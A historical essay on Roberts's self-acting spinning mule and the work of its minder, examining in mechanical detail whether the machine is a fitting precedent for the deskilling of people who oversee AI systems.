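# The self-acting spinning mule and the skill of its minder: a precedent for human oversight of AI?

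## The spinning mule, its workers and the argument about AI

The spinning mule is a machine that turns cotton or wool into yarn. Samuel Crompton, a Lancashire inventor, built the first one in 1779, and from about 1790 to 1900 it was the most common spinning machine in the cotton trade. Workers had to power early mules themselves and control the winding of the finished thread by hand. In 1825 and 1830 the engineer Richard Roberts patented a self-acting mule, which went through its whole cycle under mechanical control and automatically made corrections that workers had previously made by feel. A worker called the minder stayed beside it to watch it and fix what went wrong.

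A programmer who used to write code and now reviews code from an AI system has been through a similar change of job. Many researchers fear that people in that position will lose the skill they need for reviewing, and the mule looks like a precedent. Whether it is a good one depends on what the minder did all day and what became of the minder's skill.

"Self-acting" describes the mule's cycle of movements, but no mill left the machine to run unattended. A minder and two assistants tended each pair of mules for as long as the pair ran, and threads on a big machine broke several times a minute.

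### How a mule makes yarn

Cotton reaches the mule as roving, a long loose rope of fibres so soft that it pulls apart in the fingers. To make yarn, the machine draws the roving out thinner and then twists it, which presses the fibres together until friction holds them. The rovings first pass between pairs of rollers, which stretch the cotton because the front pair turns much faster than the ones behind it. A wheeled carriage faces the rollers and carries a long row of spindles, one for each thread. These are slim rods that spin at several thousand turns a minute. On the outward stroke, the carriage rolls about five feet away from the rollers, letting out thread while the spindles twist it.

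The carriage moves slightly faster than the rollers deliver cotton, and the resulting pull evens the yarn. Twist settles first in the thin places and stiffens them. A thick place stays soft and stretches under the pull until it is thin enough to take twist as well. So even on Crompton's machine, the pull and twist corrected some of the unevenness without anyone's help.

At the end of the outward stroke, the rollers and spindles stop. The spindles then turn backwards briefly to free the coils of thread near their tips, which is called backing off. On the inward stroke, the carriage runs back towards the rollers while the spindles wind up the new thread. Each spindle builds a cop, a cone-ended package of yarn, and a wire called the faller presses on the threads to guide them to the right place on it. Winding was the difficult part because the cop changes shape as it grows, which changes the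 right spindle speed. Around 1890, a large mule had 1,320 spindles and repeated this cycle four times a minute.

Spinners measure the fineness of yarn by its count. *The Creation of a Gendered Division of Labor in Mule Spinning* (Tertzakian, 2024) defines the English count as the number of 840-yard hanks that weigh one pound. A pound of count 28 yarn is therefore 23,520 yards long, and a higher count means a finer yarn. Crompton's machine of the early 1780s could reach counts in the 80s, or roughly 38 miles of thread from a pound of cotton.

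### Two machines side by side

Crompton took the rollers from Richard Arkwright's water frame and the moving carriage from James Hargreaves's spinning jenny, and the mule got its name from this crossbreeding. The earliest mules had twenty or thirty spindles and stood in people's homes. By the end of the 1780s some had 130. Mules were first driven by water power in 1790 and by steam in 1795, but as Tertzakian points out, these engines only assisted, and workers still had to move the carriage and wind the thread by hand. In 1818 William Eaton improved the winding with two faller wires and a mechanism for backing off, and Roberts's two patents followed.

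Mills took up the self-acting mule quickly for ordinary yarn. By December 1834 more than sixty mills were running it, with between 300,000 and 400,000 spindles, on counts from 16 to 40. Fine yarn needed gentler handling, and hand mules went on spinning the very finest counts into the 1890s and beyond. Automation was therefore gradual. The trade used both machines for some sixty years, and many people still practised the old skill daily long after Roberts had mechanised it.

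Before the machines, women and children did nearly all the spinning in England. Tertzakian collected 845 observations of individual spinners, covering 1788 to 1792, from the wage records of Samuel Oldknow, a muslin manufacturer who put spinning out to workers in Lancashire. Men and women often earned the same rate for the same yarn. But the finest yarn, which paid best, was spun on longer mules that took more upper-body strength, so men came to monopolise it even before spinning moved into factories.

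By the 1830s the men had unions and high wages, and mill owners hoped the self-acting mule would let them hire cheaper women and children instead, but mostly it didn't. The historians William Lazonick, Mary Freifeld and Michael Huberman have argued about why. Tertzakian lists the possible reasons as the unions' power to keep others out, the men's greater effectiveness as supervisors of the work, and the cost of reorganising the industry. Because a union can protect a job whether or not it takes skill, the fact that men kept the work is little evidence that it was skilled.

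Historians often call all of these workers spinners. In this report, a spinner is someone who worked a hand mule, and a minder is someone in charge of a pair of self-acting mules. Both had assistants called piecers, who rejoined broken threads and might one day have mules of their own.

### Oversight and three kinds of deskilling

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, define oversight as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override what an automated system does. By that definition, the minder of a self-acting mule was a busy overseer.

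Mitchell and colleagues worry about learned systems, whose behaviour comes from training on data and was not written out by a designer. A language model, the kind of learned system behind today's chatbots, can have abilities that nobody programmed or expected, and these may be unreliable and fail in unfamiliar ways. An AI agent uses such a model to carry out a task with many steps, often faster than its user can follow.

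"Deskilling" is a harder word because writers use it in three senses. Belshaw (2026), in *On deskilling, mis-skilling, and never-skilling*, traces the idea to Harry Braverman's book *Labor and Monopoly Capital*. The first sense comes from Braverman's subject, the design of jobs under capitalism.

**Job deskilling** is a change that makes a job require less skill, whoever holds it. In *Be Wary of Digital Deskilling*, Newport expects this in software because he thinks managing a set of coding agents takes much less skill than writing elegant code from scratch. If that is right, the job requires less skill as soon as an employer makes the switch, even though the programmers are still as skilled as they were before.

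**Skill decay** is a person's loss of a skill through lack of practice. For example, a pilot who used to land by hand every week leaves the landings to the autopilot for two years, then lands clumsily when the autopilot fails.

**Training loss** affects people who never had the skill. For example, a graduate might spend their first three years at a software company approving an agent's code and never learn to write any. Belshaw calls this "never-skilling".

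Published arguments conflate these. *De-skilling, Cognitive Offloading, and Misplaced Responsibilities* (2025), a paper on AI tools for designers, combines skill decay and training loss in one definition and illustrates it with a flight crew who relied on automated settings and didn't notice that their plane had wandered 70 miles off course. The paper rightly offers this only as a possible case of deskilling, since the crew may have been able to navigate but not been looking.

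*When Autonomy Breaks* (2025), which treats the erosion of human autonomy as an existential risk, draws a looser parallel. For its historical precedent, it cites Kunst's study of the falling demand for skilled production workers, which covered wages and employment in more than 160 countries. It then cites a survey in which office workers reported putting less mental effort into tasks they did with generative AI. Labour demand and mental effort are different things, and neither study, as the paper describes them, measured whether anyone became less skilled.

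Even deskilling doesn't follow automatically from a new machine. *Labor, Capital, and Machine* (2026), which applies Marxist theories of work to the design of computer systems, accepts that machinery makes employers less dependent on specialists, but agrees with Braverman's critics that this link isn't fixed. Atack, an economic historian, measured the effect in American manufacturing, using a study of hand and machine labour that the US Department of Labor produced in 1899. Powered machinery accounted for only 7 to 15 percent of the deskilling in the sample, less than the finer division of labour in larger workshops. These figures cover American manufacturing in general, so they don't show what happened in a Lancashire spinning room, but they make it risky to blame a new machine for every change in a job that followed it.

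### The argument in four premises

The argument from the mule to AI runs like this:

1. The machine takes over the routine corrections that a skilled worker used to make.
2. The worker, now an overseer, stops practising those corrections.
3. Without practice the skill declines, or newcomers never acquire it.
4. The overseer then misses failures that a skilled worker would have caught.

The general argument is old. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a version of it that she called "ironies of automation", in which the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to step in when needed. Mitchell and colleagues write that "oversight degrades the overseer", applying the same idea to AI agents.

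Nobody seems to have used the self-acting mule and its minder as a precedent for human oversight of AI, though several writers have come close. Endersby (2022), in *Robots in Science Fiction*, calls the mule the first robot in British factories and quotes Andrew Ure, a Scottish chemist who toured the mills in the 1830s and admired in it the "thought, feeling, and tact" of an experienced workman, but Endersby's theme is the owners' dream of a worker who never strikes. According to Knowable Magazine, the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson draw lessons for AI from the early spinning machines, but those lessons concern jobs and wages. Matteo Pasquinelli's essay in e-flux adapts nineteenth-century theories of labour and automation to machine learning, but it is not about the minder's watch over the machine either. The comparison therefore has no standard version to defend or attack, and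 its premises should be tested one at a time because each can be true or false separately.

The first premise is only partly true of the mule, since Roberts's mechanism took over some corrections and left others to the minder. The second can be false even when the first is true, because the remaining work may exercise the same skill as the work that has gone, or the operator may keep practising the old work elsewhere. The third can also be false, because some skills survive years of disuse, and newcomers can sometimes learn in a classroom or on a simulator what they no longer learn on the job.

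The fourth premise tacitly assumes that good oversight needs the old skill. If overseeing a machine took much less skill than doing the work, an overseer could do the job well without all of the old skill. Mitchell and colleagues think the opposite is true of AI agents, because whoever approves an agent's steps has to judge each one as an expert in the task would, while also keeping track of the agent's plan and what it has already done. Newport's forecast fits this view, though it may not appear to at first. Newport expects managing agents to be an easier job but to produce less stable software, which suggests that the skill the job no longer requires helped keep software stable.

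An overseer can also miss failures when the third premise is false. The flight crew may be one example. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) describes another, in which AI could produce more output than human reviewers can check long before any of it is too difficult for experts to understand. It cites a prediction by the AI company Anthropic that human review will become the bottleneck in AI development if people can't review code as fast as the company's Claude models generate it. A reviewer in that position may be as skilled as ever but lacks time, and more practice at writing code wouldn't provide it.

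## How winding was corrected by hand and then by Roberts's mechanism

Most of the corrections that Roberts mechanised came after the yarn was made. At the end of the outward stroke, several hundred finished threads lay stretched between the rollers and the spindles. They then had to be wound onto the spindles without breaking, tangling or going slack.

*Spinning*, an article in the 1842 edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, describes the hand spinner's movements. When the outward stroke ended, the driving belt moved onto a loose pulley, a wheel that turns freely on its shaft, and the machine stopped. With one hand the spinner turned back the fly-wheel, which drove all the spindles, to free the coils at their tips. With the other he lowered the faller wire. He then pushed the carriage in, steering the faller with one hand and turning the fly-wheel forwards with the other. When the carriage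 reached the rollers, he lifted the faller, which threw a few coils of thread back up to the spindle tips, and the belt went on again for the next stroke.

The engineer Joseph Nasmith (1890) describes the self-acting mechanism part by part in *Modern Cotton Spinning Machinery, Its Principles and Construction*. His example is a mule that Platt Brothers were selling sixty years after Roberts's second patent, so some of its refinements are certainly later than Roberts, but the main winding parts are not. When the Manchester mechanics Lakin and Wain (1864) patented an *Improvement in Self-Acting Mules*, they listed the quadrant, its screw and nut, the winding chain and the two fallers as well-known parts of "the Roberts spinning mule".

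### Backing off

While a mule is twisting, each thread runs up the bare top of its spindle in a few open coils (Nasmith counts two or three) and slips over the tip once per turn. Each slip adds a twist without winding any yarn on. Before winding can start, the coils have to come off so that the thread can leave the tip and lie against the cop. Three coils on a spindle a quarter of an inch thick hold a little under two and a half inches of yarn, and backing off releases that much on every spindle at once.

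Freshly spun yarn is tightly twisted, so wherever it goes slack it curls into small loops, which the trade called snarls. The hand spinner therefore had to let yarn off the spindles with one hand and, in step with this, bring the faller down with the other to take it up. If the faller came down too slowly, the threads snarled. If it came down too fast, it pulled on threads still wrapped round the spindles and could stretch or break them. The spinner could see a sagging thread and correct for it, but had little time to do so.

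When the carriage on the self-actor reaches the end of its run, it pushes a lever that lets a shaft carrying several cams make half a turn. The cams disconnect the rollers and the carriage from the drive. The belt slides onto the loose pulley, and a cone-shaped clutch grips the driving pulley, stops it, and turns it backwards, along with the spindles. The same backward motion winds up a short chain that pulls the faller down, so one source of movement now drives both actions that the spinner had to coordinate with two hands. A second wire, the counter-faller, stays just below the threads until the carriage starts to move in, then rises to take up any remaining slack.

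Backing off ends when the faller is in the right place to begin winding, not after a set time. As the faller comes down, it raises a lever, which slips over a small roller and locks once it is high enough. This disengages the reversing clutch, frees the carriage and connects the gear that draws it in. The three actions follow so quickly that Nasmith treats them as simultaneous. The carriage goes in even if the coils have not come off properly by then.

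Nasmith acknowledged that the spindles begin to reverse slightly before the faller touches the yarn, so a short length always comes loose. This does little harm early in the building of a cop, but when the cop is nearly full, the faller travels a much shorter distance before it locks, and the same lag takes up a larger share of that distance. To correct for this, Platt Brothers used a sloping plate, moved a little at a time, to tighten the faller's chain gradually as the cops grew. Nasmith thought absolute accuracy was "hardly practicable" here and that the approximation worked very well.

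James Smith of Deanston, a Scottish manufacturer who patented a rival self-actor, designed a mule that did without the backward turn. According to *Spinning*, an extra wire lay about a quarter of an inch below the threads during the outward stroke. At the right moment a spring raised the wire, which stripped the coils off over the tops of the spindles. No spinner had removed the coils this way. Because a mechanism could produce the result of a skilled movement without copying the movement, how hard a job is for a person is a poor guide to how hard it was to mechanise.

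### Building the cop

A finished cop is a cylinder with a cone at each end. It has no bobbin, so its strength comes from how the yarn lies. The first stretch of yarn goes round a little more than an inch of bare spindle in close coils. Each later layer starts slightly higher and covers a slightly greater length, until the layers form a double cone called the cop bottom. The cop is then at its full thickness and only gets taller, as each new layer lies on the upper cone and starts slightly higher than the one before.

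The faller lays each layer of thread in two passes. It first drops quickly from the narrow top, or nose, of the cop to the base of the upper cone, laying a few widely spaced coils. It then climbs slowly back, laying closely spaced coils, and reaches the nose just as the carriage reaches the rollers.

The hand spinner traced this path with one hand on every stroke, while raising the starting point slightly as the cop grew. Putting one 840-yard hank on each spindle took 480 strokes of 63 inches. A faller that rose too slowly piled yarn up low on the cone, and one that rose too quickly left too little there. Either mistake spoiled the surface for the next layer. The same wire guided every thread on the machine, so one bad hand movement affected hundreds of cops.

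On a self-actor, the shaper sets the faller's path. It consists of a long iron rail near the floor and the sloping plates that support it. As the carriage runs in, a small roller connected to the faller travels along the top edge of the rail. The linkage lowers the faller wire where the rail rises and raises it where the rail falls. The rail's short, steep rise makes the wire drop quickly, and the long, gentle descent that follows makes it climb slowly. A person could tell from the rail's profile how the faller would move.

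A fixed rail would put every layer in the same place, so the shaper also has to change slowly from stroke to stroke. The ends of the rail rest on the sloping plates, and a screw draws the plates along underneath. A ratchet wheel turns the screw one tooth at a time. As the plates move, the rail sinks, which raises the starting point of the next layer. While the cop bottom is being built, the inner end of the rail sinks faster than the outer end, which tilts the rail and lengthens the faller's journey. Later the rail gradually becomes more level and the journey shortens. Coarse yarn fills a cop in fewer layers than fine yarn, so the screw has to move the plates faster.

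Smith's mule built its cops on the same principle, with a ratchet wheel that moved on by one tooth at each traverse of the carriage. When a set of cops was complete, turning a winch returned the screw-driven pin to its starting point. Both shapers advanced a set amount with each stroke and did not measure the cop. If the roving was thicker than the mill had planned for, the cops would fatten too quickly while the plates kept moving at the usual rate.

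### Turning the spindles at the right speed

A spindle takes up one circumference of yarn per turn, so

turns needed = length of yarn ÷ (π × diameter).

A 63-inch stretch of yarn needs about 80 turns to wind onto a bare spindle a quarter of an inch thick, which has a circumference of 0.785 inches. On a cop 1.25 inches thick, with a circumference of 3.93 inches, it needs about 16. These diameters are illustrative. Nasmith calculates 64.3 turns for a spindle five-sixteenths of an inch thick.

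Even one turn too few at the thickest part of that cop leaves nearly four inches of loose yarn, which will snarl or wind on softly. One turn too many would need nearly four inches more yarn than is available, and the thread would stretch thin or snap. Softness was a particular problem at the nose. Nasmith describes how slack winding leaves the nose spongy, so that when someone later draws the yarn off, several coils come away together in a tangle and go to waste. The trade called such a cop "halched".

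The right spindle speed changes in two ways. Over many strokes, as the cop bottom thickens, the number of turns per stroke has to come down gradually. The speed also has to change within every stroke, because each layer lies on a cone. At the base of the cone, where our cop is 1.25 inches thick, the spindle should make about a quarter of a turn per inch of carriage travel. At the nose, if that is still a quarter of an inch thick, the spindle should make about one and a quarter turns per inch. The spindles therefore have to speed up roughly fivefold, relative to the carriage, in the few seconds of the inward run. A whole layer on the cone needs between 16 and 80 turns, depending on how the faller distributes the yarn.

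The hand spinner managed both changes with his hand on the fly-wheel. According to *Spinning*, he turned it "with such force" that the threads wound on "with a uniform and proper tension". This describes the result but almost nothing of how he judged it. The wheel drove the spindles through bands, so tight yarn presumably made it harder to turn, and slack yarn would have been visible along the whole length of the carriage. It is reasonable to call this winding by feel, but that is an inference from the way the machine worked, and there is little direct testimony. The encyclopaedia says that skill came only through "assiduous practice", but it is describing people working at household spinning wheels in the early eighteenth century. Andrew Ure's remark about the workman's feeling and tact was a visitor's praise of the machine. Neither is a mule spinner's own account of what a correctly wound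 thread felt like.

A single wheel turned all the spindles, so the spinner could not wind one thread more tightly than the next. Any pull he felt through the wheel was the combined pull of several hundred threads.

### The quadrant and its nut

Roberts's solution to the speed problem uses an iron arm, a chain and a drum. The arm pivots near its foot and has a toothed arc of about a quarter of a circle, hence the name quadrant. The chain runs from a nut on the arm to the drum, which sits on the carriage, and gears connect the drum to the spindles. When the carriage runs in, it moves away from the arm and pulls chain off the drum, which turns the spindles.

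If the arm stood still, each inch of carriage travel would pull one inch of chain off the drum, and the spindles would make the same number of turns per inch throughout the stroke. But the arm swings forward, following the carriage, so less chain comes off the drum. As it swings from upright to level, the arm moves mostly forwards at the start and mostly downwards at the end. Its movement therefore reduces the chain pulled off the drum a lot early in the stroke and very little later on, so the spindles start slowly and then speed up, as the shape of the cone requires. A cord drives the arm from the same shaft that helps to draw in the carriage, so the two stay in step even as the carriage speeds up and slows down.

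The nut's position on the arm sets the strength of this effect. When the nut is close to the pivot, it barely moves as the arm swings, so the spindles turn almost evenly, which suits a bare spindle. Further out, it travels through a larger arc and slows the spindles more at the start of the stroke.

Simple geometry gives an idea of the amounts, using invented dimensions and treating the chain as horizontal and the drum as a plain cylinder. Suppose the arm swings from upright to level, at a steady rate relative to the carriage, over a run of 63 inches. When the arm is at an angle θ from upright and the nut is r inches from the pivot, the nut moves forward (πr ÷ 126) × cos θ inches for each inch the carriage travels. The drum lets out chain to make up the rest of the inch. Each inch of chain let out is assumed to turn the spindle 1.27 times, which is correct for a spindle a quarter of an inch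 thick. The table shows the turns per inch of carriage travel at four points in the stroke.

| Nut's distance from pivot | Start | One third in | Two thirds in | End | Turns in whole stroke |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 inches | 1.27 | 1.27 | 1.27 | 1.27 | 80 |
| 16 inches | 0.77 | 0.83 | 1.02 | 1.27 | 60 |
| 32 inches | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 1.27 | 39 |

Each row shows the change that the swing of the arm produces within a single stroke. The columns show the slower change as the nut moves outwards while the cop thickens. With the nut 32 inches out, the spindles speed up about fivefold during the stroke, enough for a cone that narrows from 1.25 to 0.25 inches.

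A screw inside the arm moves the nut. In the Platt mule, the screw's thread is coarser near the pivot, so the nut moves faster at first. Nasmith explains that this is because another sixteenth of an inch of yarn adds a sixth to the thickness of a cop three-eighths of an inch thick, but only a twelfth to one three-quarters of an inch thick. Once the cop reaches its full thickness, the nut stays where it is while the rest of the cop is built.

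Spindles taper towards the tip, so the nose of the cop gets narrower as it climbs. In Nasmith's example the spindle narrows from a quarter of an inch to an eighth, which doubles the turns needed to wind the same ten inches of yarn. Without extra speed at the end of the stroke, the later layers would have soft noses. The usual remedy was a peg on the quadrant arm that pressed against the chain as the carriage neared the end of its run. This bent the chain, shortened its reach and gave the spindles extra speed. In some mules the peg met the chain a little earlier on each stroke. The Platt mule instead wound the chain up by small amounts as the cop grew. Inventors were still working on the problem in 1871, when John Dodd of Oldham patented another way to add speed at the nose. His patent, *Improvement in Self-Acting Mules for Spinning*, describes the quadrant and chain as the most common winding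 arrangement then in use.

The quadrant also worked less smoothly than its geometry suggests. The inventor of another mule complained, in an American patent with the same title as Dodd's, that the old quadrant screw slowed the spindles in uneven steps as the cop grew. Patent applicants have a motive to find fault with existing machines, but the complaint fits the mechanism, because the screw turned only now and then while the cop thickened on every stroke.

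### Fixed programme and response to the yarn

Grace's Guide's *Richard Roberts*, a page in an online history of British industry, reprints a Manchester newspaper article from November 1825 about Roberts's first self-actor. The machine had 120 spindles and stood in a room heated by pans of charcoal. Once its movements had been adjusted, it spun nineteen stretches of count 40 yarn without breaking a thread, and then generally ran for half an hour at a time without a break on the inward run. The reporter judged the invention by these inward breaks because breaks on the outward run had nothing to do with Roberts's patent. The reporter also claimed that the tension of the yarn in winding was "always precisely the same", from bare spindle to full cop.

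That was too optimistic. The 1825 machine was not a success, and Grace's Guide records that the improved version Roberts patented in 1830 took £12,000 to develop. The claim also overstates what a quadrant could do. A quadrant and a shaper carry out a fixed programme, determined by their shapes and settings, whatever the yarn is doing. Tension stays even only if the cop grows at the rate for which they were set.

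Most of the self-actor did not respond to the state of the yarn during a stroke. The cam shaft changed over the clutches at each end of the run. A worm gear counted the turns of the main shaft and shifted the belt when the yarn had received its planned twist. The faller followed the rail, and the spindles followed the quadrant. People could alter any of these between runs by changing a wheel, a screw or a stop.

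A weighted lever pressed the counter-faller wire upwards against the underside of the threads, and it rose until their combined downward pull balanced the weight. The wire rose further to take up any slack and sank when the yarn tightened. Nasmith contrasts the winding faller, whose action he calls "positive", with the counter-faller, which he calls a regulator of tension. But the counter-faller only absorbed the error and didn't change the speed of the spindles, so if the speed was wrong on one stroke it would be wrong again on the next.

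Correcting the speed meant using the wire's position to move the nut, and the device that did this was called a governing motion. In Nasmith's account it works as follows:

1. The last stroke has made the cop slightly thicker, but the nut has not moved, so the spindles begin the new stroke a little too fast.
2. The threads tighten and push the counter-faller down.
3. A lever hanging on a chain between the two fallers drops, and a tooth on it catches in a pulley on the carriage.
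4. The pulley stops turning and grips an endless band, which the moving carriage now drags along. The band turns the quadrant's screw.
5. The nut moves outwards, the spindles slow down, the threads ease, and the counter-faller rises and releases the tooth.

Engineers today would call this a feedback loop, because the result of the winding alters later winding. On fine yarn, which thickens the cop very slowly, several strokes might pass before the mechanism acted.

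The governing motion moved the nut outwards when the yarn was tight, but did not move it back when the yarn was slack. This was a reasonable simplification, because a growing cop always needs slower winding, so the predictable error is always towards tightness. If the nut went too far, however, the winding stayed soft until the cop had grown enough to match the nut's position, unless somebody intervened.

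It is uncertain when Roberts's mules first had this loop. By 1864 Lakin and Wain treated the hanging chain and lever as standard equipment. They also wrote that it was "well known" that tight yarn depresses the counter-faller and that raising the nut reduces the winding. They contributed a drum with spiral threads for the lever's catch to engage. In 1873 Metcalf and Gibbons patented an *Improvement in Self-Acting Spinning-Mules* that also turned the screw when the yarn was too tight. On any mule without a governing motion, the minder had to decide when to move the nut.

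Other inventors had earlier built mechanisms that responded to the yarn's tension. Benjamin Lapham of Massachusetts, whose *Self-Acting Mule for Spinning* received an American patent in 1840, used a weighted wire that rose when the threads became too slack and lowered a guide bar, which brought the winding back to an even tension. This corrected an error that Platt's governing motion did not address. Smith's mule controlled the tension without sensing it. During winding, it drove the spindles through gears that could divide the motion between the spindles and a pulley, which was held back by a weighted band. When the threads pulled hard enough, the pulley slipped and took some of the motion away from the spindles. Smith could thus set the tension directly by sliding a weight along a lever, and the spindle speed adjusted automatically. The mule still needed a separate, preset device to press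 harder on the band for the first few strokes on bare spindles.

So the first premise of the argument, that the machine takes over the worker's routine corrections, needs qualifying even for winding. Roberts's mechanism achieved the results of those corrections mostly by making them unnecessary. A cop grows in much the same way every time, so an engineer could work out in advance the adjustments the spinner had been making stroke by stroke, and build them into the shape of a rail or the swing of an arm. The self-actor could respond to the yarn only where someone had provided a wire, a weight or a slipping pulley for the purpose, whereas the hand spinner could also respond when the threads did something nobody had anticipated.

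Even those responses depended on all the threads together, because the counter-faller ran under them all and moved with their total pull. On a mule with 1,200 spindles, one broken thread reduced that pull by less than a tenth of one percent, far too little to move the wire noticeably.

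## What the minder still had to correct

A single broken thread had almost no effect on the mule's mechanism, so people had to find it. On a 1,200-spindle mule of the 1920s, five or six threads broke every minute, and the two piecers had to mend each one within 15 to 20 seconds while the machine kept moving. The repair took under three seconds. A piecer picked up the loose end, held it against the roving coming from the rollers, and rolled a forefinger slightly against the thumb. The piecers spent the rest of the time spotting the break and reaching it, along a machine that could be well over a hundred feet long. If a thread broke on the inward run, the piecer sometimes had to stop the spindle to find the end.

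At that rate, each thread lasted three to four hours on average before it broke. Piecing took quick eyes and fingers, but piecers had done it on hand mules too. Roberts had mechanised a different skill, winding, and the minder still had to do whatever part of it the machine did not.

### Why the cop bottom needed watching

In January 1873, more than forty years after Roberts's second patent, Metcalf and Gibbons of Preston wrote that existing governing motions needed the minder's "close attention" until the cop reached its full thickness. These devices moved the nut out along the quadrant when the yarn became too tight, but the two inventors said they often left "cut places, snarls, and backlashed cop-bottoms". Snarls come from slack yarn. The inventors did not define the other two faults, but presumably a cut place was a spot where tight winding had strained the thread, and a backlashed bottom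 was one where loose coils had tangled. If so, the minder had to watch for both tight and slack winding.

Metcalf and Gibbons blamed friction. In the usual design, a weighted lever was supposed to grip the endless band that turned the quadrant's screw, but it often slipped. The nut then stayed still while the cop went on thickening, and each stroke wound the yarn tighter than the last. A minder who saw this could correct it by turning the screw. Metcalf and three partners had patented an *Improvement in self-acting mules for spinning* in 1871, and their drawing included a crank at the top of the quadrant arm for moving the chain's attachment up or down.

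The 1873 device replaced the slipping weight with solid parts that pushed on one another. A rod hung from the counter-faller, and tighter yarn made it hang lower. If the rod hung low enough on the inward run, it struck a latch on the floor. The latch pushed the rod along a row of saw teeth, further if the yarn was tighter, and a catch held it at the tooth it reached. On the next outward run, the carriage drove the rod against a swinging toothed arm, which turned the screw and moved the nut out. When the yarn had slackened, the rod rose, came out of the teeth and passed over the latch, so the next push on the screw was much smaller.

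This made the correction more certain but later. The Platt mule that Nasmith described in 1890 moved its nut during the same inward run in which the yarn tightened, whereas Metcalf and Gibbons's nut moved only after that run. Neither mechanism could bring the nut back if it had gone too far. Metcalf and Gibbons therefore claimed more than their own description supports when they promised that "no attention is required" from the start of a cop to its completion.

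As patentees, Metcalf and Gibbons had reason to exaggerate, and they gave no counts of breaks or spoiled cops. Their complaint about slipping is still credible, because other inventors were working on the same part at the same time and evidently found it difficult to make it grip the band firmly and then let go. In September 1871 Peter McGovern of Lawrence, Massachusetts, patented an *Improvement in self-acting mules for spinning* in which the lever pinched the band against a stop and gripped harder whenever the band resisted. Such a grip might not let go, so McGovern added a ramp that lifted the lever off when the carriage was nearly in. In April 1873 George Wickers of North Andover, also in Massachusetts, patented a clamp whose chief merit was that it released the band without jamming.

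McGovern and Wickers did not mention the minder's attention. Only Metcalf and Gibbons said that minders had to watch the winding closely, and this claim is more believable than their promise for the new device because it described mules that mills were already running. Wickers wrote that the adjustment of the nut was "well understood by mule-spinners", so workers apparently still knew what the nut had to do even when a mechanism moved it for them.

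The mule did not always need close attention. Nasmith explains that once the cop bottom is complete, the governing motion is not used again until the next set of cops. For the rest of the winding, the main risk was a soft nose. McCreery and Crighton of Fall River, Massachusetts, patented an automatic remedy in 1874. A pin held their mechanism out of action while the bottom was forming, and then the mechanism began to press the quadrant's peg further and further onto the winding chain. On a mule with a plain peg, somebody, presumably the minder, had to adjust the peg as the cop climbed the spindle.

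### Starting, tuning and cleaning

When the cops were full, the mule stopped and the minder and piecers doffed them, or took them off the spindles. The piecers ran along the carriage pushing the cops partway up, five spindles at a time. The minder lowered the faller to guide the threads onto the bare metal below the cops, and a few turns fixed the threads there for the next set. The piecers then lifted the finished cops off, four at a time, and piled them on their left forearms. The job took a few minutes. Before the mule could start again, someone had to wind the nut back to the foot of the quadrant and return the shaper's plates to their starting position, both by hand.

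The first layers of a new cop had to be firm, or the bottom would come apart. To firm them, the minder let the mule run for a few strokes, stopped it at the start of an inward run, and took the carriage in slowly while pressing down and releasing the faller wire several times. Minders called this whipping the cop bottom. The movement was cruder than the hand spinner's and was needed only at the start of a set, but the minder still controlled the faller by hand. So the argument's second premise, that the overseer stops practising the old corrections, is not quite true of these minders. Later, many mills used a small paper tube on each spindle instead. This slowed doffing, and the minders negotiated extra pay for it.

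Minders also tuned their machines, making so many small adjustments that each mule came to work differently from the next. Some of what a minder knew was therefore about one particular pair of mules. A mule could have many settings. One American inventor, in an *Improvement in Self-Acting Spinning-Mules* patented in 1873 or 1874, wanted a machine that people with "but little experience" could operate. Yet the design had a movable lug to set how much roving ran out before the carriage started, a thumb-screw to limit how far the spindles turned back, and interchangeable gears and cams for different kinds of cotton. Even if a beginner could run such a mule day to day, someone with experience had to set it up.

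In *The Lancashire Cotton Industry*, the economist Sydney Chapman (1904) thought much less of the job. Chapman wrote that when the self-actor "was in order" the worker had only to supervise the headstocks, the frames that held the driving mechanism, and to piece broken threads. Chapman had visited many mills and talked to employers, workers and union officials, so this judgement should be taken seriously. But it applies to a mule in good order, and keeping it that way was a large part of the minder's job. If Metcalf and Gibbons were right, an ordinary mule of the early 1870s needed close watching at the start of every set even when nothing had broken down.

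Some of the minder's oversight protected people. A running mule filled the air with loose fibre, which settled on the carriage and around the rollers, and piecers had to go underneath the stretched threads to clean it off. Before mills had a fixed cleaning procedure, mules crushed boys. The machine was so long, and the air so cloudy, that a minder could mistake another minder's piecers for his own and start the carriage too soon. Under the procedure mills adopted, the minder stopped the mule with the carriage out and raised both hands above his head. The piecers ran the length of the machine bent double, carrying a cleaning cloth and brush, and then went to agreed places where the minder could see them both. He released the carriage only after they had done so. The law later made this routine compulsory. It protected the piecers without depending on anyone's skill at spinning, because the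 minder only had to see two people in two known places.

### Why hand mules lasted on fine yarn

By 1860, the self-actor had almost entirely replaced the hand mule for coarse and medium yarn. It took much longer in towns that spun fine yarn, such as Bolton, Preston and Chorley. Chapman cites the machine's price and mill owners' doubts about it as reasons, but adds that its winding was "defective" for many years.

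Fine yarn left less room for error. A yard of count 160 yarn contains a quarter as much cotton as a yard of count 40, so, other things being equal, it breaks under roughly a quarter of the pull. A small mistake in spindle speed that would leave count 40 intact could break count 160 all along the carriage. The timing of the faller also mattered more. Near the end of the inward run, the faller has to release the threads when there is just enough yarn left to coil round the bare spindle up to its tip. Nasmith warned that finer yarns needed more care here because they broke more easily, and Platt Brothers made a special mule for them with a moving stop that released the faller at the right moment.

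By this time the hand mule was itself partly automatic. According to Chapman, engines at first drove the carriage only on its outward run, so one spinner could work a pair of mules by pushing one carriage back by hand while the other ran out. As mules grew heavier, engines began to help drive the carriage back in. On fine yarn, then, the trade had mechanised the heavy work but still relied on the spinner for winding, the delicate part that the self-actor did worst.

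The self-actor gained ground after the American Civil War cut off much of Lancashire's cotton in the 1860s. Mills had to spin short-fibred Indian cotton, and machine makers improved their mules to cope with it. In the Bolton district, the number of pairs of hand mules fell from 1,300 to 516 in the five years to 1882, according to figures Chapman got from the secretary of the local spinners' union. Glasgow's last hand mules disappeared in about 1887.

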